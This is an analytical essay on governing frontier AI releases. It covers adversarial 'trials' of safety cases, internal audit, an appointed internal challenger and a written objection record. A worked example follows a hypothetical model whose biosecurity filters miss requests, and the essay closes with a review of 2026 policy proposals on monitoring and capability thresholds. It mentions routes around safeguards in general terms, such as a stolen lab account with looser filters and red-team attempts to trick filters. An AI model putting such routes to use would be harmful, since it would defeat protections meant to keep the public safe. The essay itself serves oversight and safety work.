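Clymer and colleagues propose putting AI systems "on trial". The developer argues that its system is safe, and a group of outside experts argues that it isn't. The two sides answer each other several times and meet in person. An evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, considers both cases and decides.

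They share Leveson's worry that a safety argument may leave out an important danger and that the people judging it won't notice. Someone who reads only the safety case for M, the hypothetical model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, will probably check its five sub-claims and stop. Someone writing a risk case would start with the novice, and might realise that he could buy a stolen password from a laboratory that already has an account with looser filters. The developer inspected 300 applications for such accounts, but it couldn't have learned from them about a theft that happened later.

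A criminal court presumes innocence, whereas a developer seeking approval would have to show that M is safe. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the probability of catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. At that threshold, the opposing experts wouldn't have to prove that M will probably cause a disaster, only that the developer's evidence leaves more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of one.

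The proposal borrows from the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. These committees of outside experts hold formal votes and often let the public take part. Their discussions become public unless they involve sensitive intellectual property. An AI company would have more to keep private, since a frank discussion of M would include ways to misuse it.

A proper risk case would also be expensive. Clymer and colleagues want it to receive at least as much expert effort as the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund competent red teams. If 40 employees spent three months on M's safety case, the team writing the risk case would need ten person-years to match that effort. Four months of work by the six people Apollo agreed to send to OpenAI comes to two person-years.

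The bigger difficulty is finding a neutral evaluator. Developers in the United States and the EU don't need a regulator's approval to release a model, so a company that adopted the idea on its own would have its executives judge a dispute they had a stake in. Experts hired to argue that a model is risky might also exaggerate the risk. The developer could reply, but only an evaluator who understood the subject could tell who was right.

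### Internal audit and the Three Lines Model

A company can create an independent critic without waiting for a regulator. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team that reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. The idea is based on the Three Lines Model, which Schuett had already applied to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

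The three lines model divides the work of managing risk among three groups. The people who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in fields such as compliance or security help, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors stay out of the daily work and tell the directors whether the other two groups are managing risk properly. Most listed companies have adopted the model, and the EU's code of practice divides roles in much the same way.

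Schuett is mainly concerned with what directors know. Most of them work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reported that M's filters were adequate, the head of internal audit would tell the directors how far to trust that report, and might warn them that its method was flawed.

Auditors could ask how staff chose their tests and whether they left any out. The people who build a model often also evaluate it during training, so auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that seem biased. They could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company follows the intent of its safety framework or only meets its formal requirements.

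Schuett would also make the auditors a point of contact for whistleblowers. If an engineer at OpenAI thinks a launch is a mistake, Compliance decides whether the directors should hear about it. An internal auditor would already report to the directors.

But an internal auditor does a different job from a named challenger. If an auditor found that M's developer had tested its filters on the same data used to train them, the auditor might recommend a rule against doing so and check a year later that staff were following it, while a challenger would argue for delaying the release. The Three Lines Model gives the job of challenging to specialists who also have to help the product teams, and it is hard for them to attack an argument they helped write.

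Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can gain undue influence over it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a report that found few people have expertise in both AI and auditing, so good candidates may be scarce. The paper suggests a dedicated inspector general for a government project to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. US inspectors general have legal authority to investigate and report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", whereas a private company's auditors have only the powers that its board gives them.

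### Who should look for contesting evidence

The duty to find evidence against approval could go to outside experts or internal auditors, but it could also stay with the developing team or go to an internal challenger, a regulator, or anyone who answers an open call.

| Who has the duty | Access | Incentive | Expertise | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developing team | Complete | Wants to launch | Knows the model best | Lists the doubts it can answer |
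| An internal challenger | Nearly complete | Depends on who controls the person's pay and career | High, if the person has worked on similar models | Becomes a token critic or learns not to annoy people |
| An outside reviewer | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Gains a reputation by finding problems, but may want the next contract | High in a few subjects | Runs out of time or doesn't know what to ask for |
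| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Has nothing to sell, but may face political pressure | May struggle to hire specialists | Checks the paperwork, or starts after the release |
| Anyone, through an open call | The public model and documents | Money, fame or concern | Unpredictable and occasionally exceptional | Nobody good responds, or too many people send poor reports |

No one in the table is likely to find every problem with M. An insider has the best chance of discovering that the filter test overlaps with the training data. A security researcher who has never worked in AI might be the first to think of the stolen laboratory password.

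However, if all five shared the duty equally, each could assume that another had done the work. It would be better to make one internal challenger responsible for assembling the case against approval and to have everyone else send their findings to that person. The developing team would still have to disclose every problem it knew about. This division of labour draws on Schuett and on Clymer and colleagues, but neither source proposes it. It would help with a problem that Schuett describes, which is that boards that receive many separate risk reports can suffer from "assurance fatigue", and overlapping reports may still leave gaps.

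The challenger would need enough computing power to run new tests. They would also need the red team's raw results, rather than a summary by the people whose safeguards the red team attacked. The directors, not the executives who run the launch, should appoint the challenger and set the pay. A fixed term of perhaps two years, with a guaranteed job of equal standing afterwards, would make it less risky for the challenger to be unpopular. Before each sign-off, the challenger would have to present the strongest case against approval, even if convinced that the model was safe. If the challenger had tried and the case was still weak, colleagues could treat that as some evidence of safety.

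### An objection record

An objection record is a written list of objections, each with its author, the answer and the person who accepted that answer. The version below is also a synthesis, combining the NRC's practice of answering objections in writing before a document is signed, NASA's practice of having both sides state the dispute together, and the numbered claims of a safety case.

| Field | What it contains | What it prevents |
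|---|---|---|
| Author | A name, or a code through which the challenger can reach someone who wants to stay anonymous | Rumours that nobody can follow up |
| Claim attacked | A particular claim, piece of evidence or inference | A general worry that gets a general answer |
| Evidence | What the author saw, where others can check it, and what is still unknown | Dismissal of an objection because it isn't yet a proof |
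| Severity | Whether the decision should change if the objection is right | A launch team that downgrades its own problems |
| Answer | New evidence, a change to the system, or a reason to proceed without either | The answer "noted" |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the answer, and whether the author and the challenger agree | A compromise that hides a disagreement |
| Reopening | An event that would revive the objection, with a number or date where possible | A condition so vague that nobody can tell when it occurs |

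Severity needs the most care. It should measure how much an objection would matter if it were right, while the probability that it is right should be recorded with the evidence. Otherwise staff could mark a possible route to a biological weapon as minor because they thought it unlikely, and nobody would look into it. The challenger should therefore set the severity after hearing from the launch team.

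The record also has to be short enough for an executive to read. One page with links to the evidence would be enough for most objections.

### One objection to M, from filing to sign-off

Suppose M's developer plans to launch on 15 March 2027. On 1 March an engineer files an objection to sub-claim 2, that the filters block nearly all direct requests for dangerous help. The safety case supports this sub-claim with a test in which the filters blocked 1,990 of 2,000 requests. She has found that 1,500 of those requests were also in the filters' training data, and that all ten misses were among the other 500. The filters therefore missed 2 per cent of the requests they hadn't been trained on, four times the 0.5 per cent in the safety case. She attaches the list of duplicates so that anyone can repeat the comparison.

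The challenger considers what this would mean for someone who sends 50 separate requests. If each has the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

at a miss rate of 0.5 per cent: 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

at a miss rate of 2 per cent: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

One answer might not be enough to make a weapon, but the difference is large, and the top claim depends on sub-claim 2. The challenger marks the objection as one that, if correct, should change the decision.

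On 4 March the launch team answers that 98 per cent is still "nearly all" and that account monitoring will catch anyone who keeps trying. The challenger doesn't accept this, because the red team spent its month of attacks testing whether the monitors would catch people who tried to trick the filters. Someone who asks plainly and occasionally gets through may behave quite differently. The two sides write a joint paragraph saying that they agree on the 2 per cent figure but disagree about whether it matters.

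The team then decides to fix the filters instead of continuing the argument. It retrains them and asks outside biologists to write 2,000 new requests, which it doesn't show to the engineers who do the training. On 17 March the retrained filters block 1,988 of the requests and miss 0.6 per cent, though the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. The engineer and the challenger both accept that this result supports sub-claim 2, and the authors replace the old figure in the safety case.

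But the red team attacked the filters before the repair, so its results are now weaker evidence for sub-claim 3, that a novice who tries to trick the filters will lose the account before getting enough help. Another month of attacks would delay the launch until mid-April, so the team instead repeats the red team's earlier attempts, and none gets more help than before. The challenger accepts that the old attacks still fail but points out that a determined attacker would look for new ones.

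On 22 March, a week late, the chief executive approves the release and writes that this remaining doubt is tolerable because M's account monitoring hasn't changed. The approval requires the red team to spend the next month attacking the released version. The record shows that the challenger disagrees. The objection reopens if the red team gets enough help to matter, if the filters miss more than 1 per cent of requests in a fresh monthly test, or if any of the 2,000 new requests turns up in the training data.

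The chief executive may have made the wrong decision, but if M later helps someone make a weapon, an investigator can find out what the chief executive knew and why it didn't seem serious enough to wait. A revised safety case might have mentioned only the excellent new test, and not that the same repair had made the red team's results out of date.

### When an objection can be closed

If the company only has to record an objection, it can do so and launch the next morning. The record would help an investigator after an accident, but it might do nothing to prevent one. If the company has to resolve every objection, anyone can hold up a release by raising a doubt that no experiment could settle, such as whether M will behave differently in five years. Staff would also be under pressure to call a doubt resolved when it wasn't.

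Requiring an answer avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide whether the answer is good enough. The requirement adds little if the launch team decides, and letting the challenger decide gives the challenger a veto.

A challenger's veto would probably stop some bad releases, and it would be much harder to ignore than a memo. But if only one serious objection in ten turned out to be right, a veto would delay nine sound releases for every bad one it stopped. Those delays would be justified if the bad release would help someone start an epidemic, but not if it would give slightly worse tax advice. A challenger with a veto would also have to consider the effects of delay, and might stop mentioning doubts that didn't seem serious enough to stop a launch.

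The people who hold existing vetoes are supposed to weigh both sides. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs give vetoes to several senior leaders. Anthropic's policy gives senior executives, the board and the Trust veto points over big advances in capability, and Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers these among the policy's most important commitments. None of these people has the separate job of arguing against approval.

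A duty to give reasons burdens the company much less. An executive who has to explain in writing why they are dismissing a serious objection may realize that the objection is important. But a confident executive can satisfy the rule in two sentences, and nobody else has to find them convincing.

Sending the dispute to the board brings in people who aren't responsible for the launch date. But directors can't review every objection, and they may lack the expertise to judge a technical argument. They would need a short statement of the dispute, accepted by both sides, before the release.

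The best rule for closing an objection probably depends on its severity. A company could just record minor objections. Before the approvers sign, it would have to answer any objection that would weaken a claim in the safety case. If the challenger rejected the answer to an objection that should change the decision, the release would wait while the dispute went to the directors. They would have five business days to allow or stop the release, and failing to reply wouldn't count as consent. The challenger could delay a release by a week but not block it.

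In M's case, the chief executive's decision of 22 March would have gone to the directors if the challenger had rated the remaining doubt at the highest severity. The same rule would require OpenAI's leadership to tell the directors before overruling a serious objection. Anthropic would mainly have to send staff criticisms to its directors sooner.

### Objections to the objection record

A company could appoint a junior employee with no budget, collect a few harmless objections and describe itself as self-critical. The experiments on assigned dissent also suggest that people tend to discount an argument when they know someone had to make it. Directors can reduce the problem by choosing someone who already doubts the company's approach, and by asking after each release which tests or safeguards changed because of an objection. If nothing changes for a year, the challenger may have no real influence.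 Rewarding the challenger for the number of objections would encourage trivial ones.

Delay is a reasonable worry in an industry that releases models every few weeks. Thirty objections in launch week could delay a useful product by a month, and some customers might go to a rival with weaker safeguards. Much of this delay would come from challengers starting late. A challenger who begins with the first capability tests can raise most problems while the engineers are still working on them, and under the rule above only the most severe objections could delay a release. Some delay is also intended, as when M launched a week late because its filters needed work.

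A complete record would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it would list the known ways to defeat a company's safeguards. The company can store working attacks in a restricted file and describe them in the record only in general terms. Outsiders could see the number of serious objections and a summary of each, with a statement from the challenger that the summary isn't misleading. Even so, the secrecy would leave fewer people able to notice a bad answer to an objection.

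Lawyers will probably like the record least. If M helped someone kill people, the victims' families would ask for the record in court, and an objection that predicted the attack could be their best evidence. California's suit against OpenAI already depends partly on what the company knew. To avoid creating such evidence, a manager might tell staff to raise their doubts by telephone instead of in writing.

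However, the record would also contain the company's answers. Illinois's ban on misleading statements about risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a careful answer written before the launch is good evidence of both. A careless answer wouldn't give the same protection, so companies would have a reason to answer carefully. Legislators could also require every large developer to keep a record, so that no company gained an advantage by writing nothing down.

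The hardest problem is interpreting a record with no objections, which may mean that the model has no serious flaws, that nobody looked for them, or that nobody dared to object. The directors could learn more by testing the challenger. For example, a colleague could plant ten mistakes in a practice version of a safety case and count how many the challenger finds.

Suppose the directors think there is a 50 per cent chance that the real case contains a serious flaw. If the challenger usually finds two planted mistakes out of ten, a blank record should reduce that chance only slightly:

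(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent

If the challenger usually finds nine, a blank record is far more reassuring:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent

Real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones, so even the 9 per cent is optimistic. A challenger with no objections should at least have to list what they examined, what they couldn't examine, and the strongest objection they considered and rejected.

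### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately proposed that developers should have to establish more about safety before going ahead.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The requirements for the first threshold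 would focus on whether people can monitor the model.

This would shift the burden of proof to developers. If OpenAI applied the rule strictly, it would wait if the evidence about monitoring was inconclusive, whereas inconclusive evidence on the night before the Challenger launch led to a decision to go ahead. But perplexity can show only when a demonstration is due. Someone still has to judge whether it succeeded, and OpenAI doesn't appear to name anyone to do this or to argue that it failed. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot.

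*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is more specific about who would do the checking. It outlines five principles for legislation, which Diario TI summarises in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. They could also stop models from passing capability thresholds, set by a qualified agency, without equivalent improvements in safety.

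The burden of proof differs between the two blocking powers. To block a model because its risk is unacceptable, a regulator would presumably have to show that the risk exists, whereas once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer would have to show that safety had kept up. The second power is much stronger when the evidence is unclear, but Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

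Anthropic's other proposals this year have also varied on this point. In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that governments should block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high safety standards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that his September essay suggested checkpoints at which developers would need evidence of specific safety properties. Both ideas put the burden mainly on the developer.

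A bill that Anthropic drafted in October would make the government responsible for the case against a model's release. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block the release, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, expects the bill's effect to depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". Anthropic hadn't published the full text when he wrote. M could be a difficult case under such a law, because its developer might be unable to show that M is safe and officials might be unable to prove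 that an attack was imminent.

Amodei's November essay also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time a company couldn't use a much more capable model to help build its next frontier models, except for safety work. A challenger could use those weeks to look for problems. But the wait doesn't seem to apply to public release, so customers might have the model before the challenger finished.

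Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under the ban, a developer couldn't get permission by producing a better safety case, though someone would still have to decide which models were too powerful.

Amodei would also require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and confirm that the measures worked as claimed, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). The licensed testers and embedded evaluators would be well placed to find evidence against approval, and a regulator that could block a release would have a reason to ask for it. But the published summaries of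 the proposal don't mention anyone with a duty to present the case against the developer.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports mandatory risk assessments but asks who would audit them, decide what they must contain, and judge whether they were good enough. He thinks embedded evaluators could be a partial answer. He also worries that companies could game the requirement, and points out that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could likewise file a tidy record of objections with the regulator while the serious arguments took place elsewhere. A law requiring an objection record would therefore have to apply to the record approvers read before they sign.
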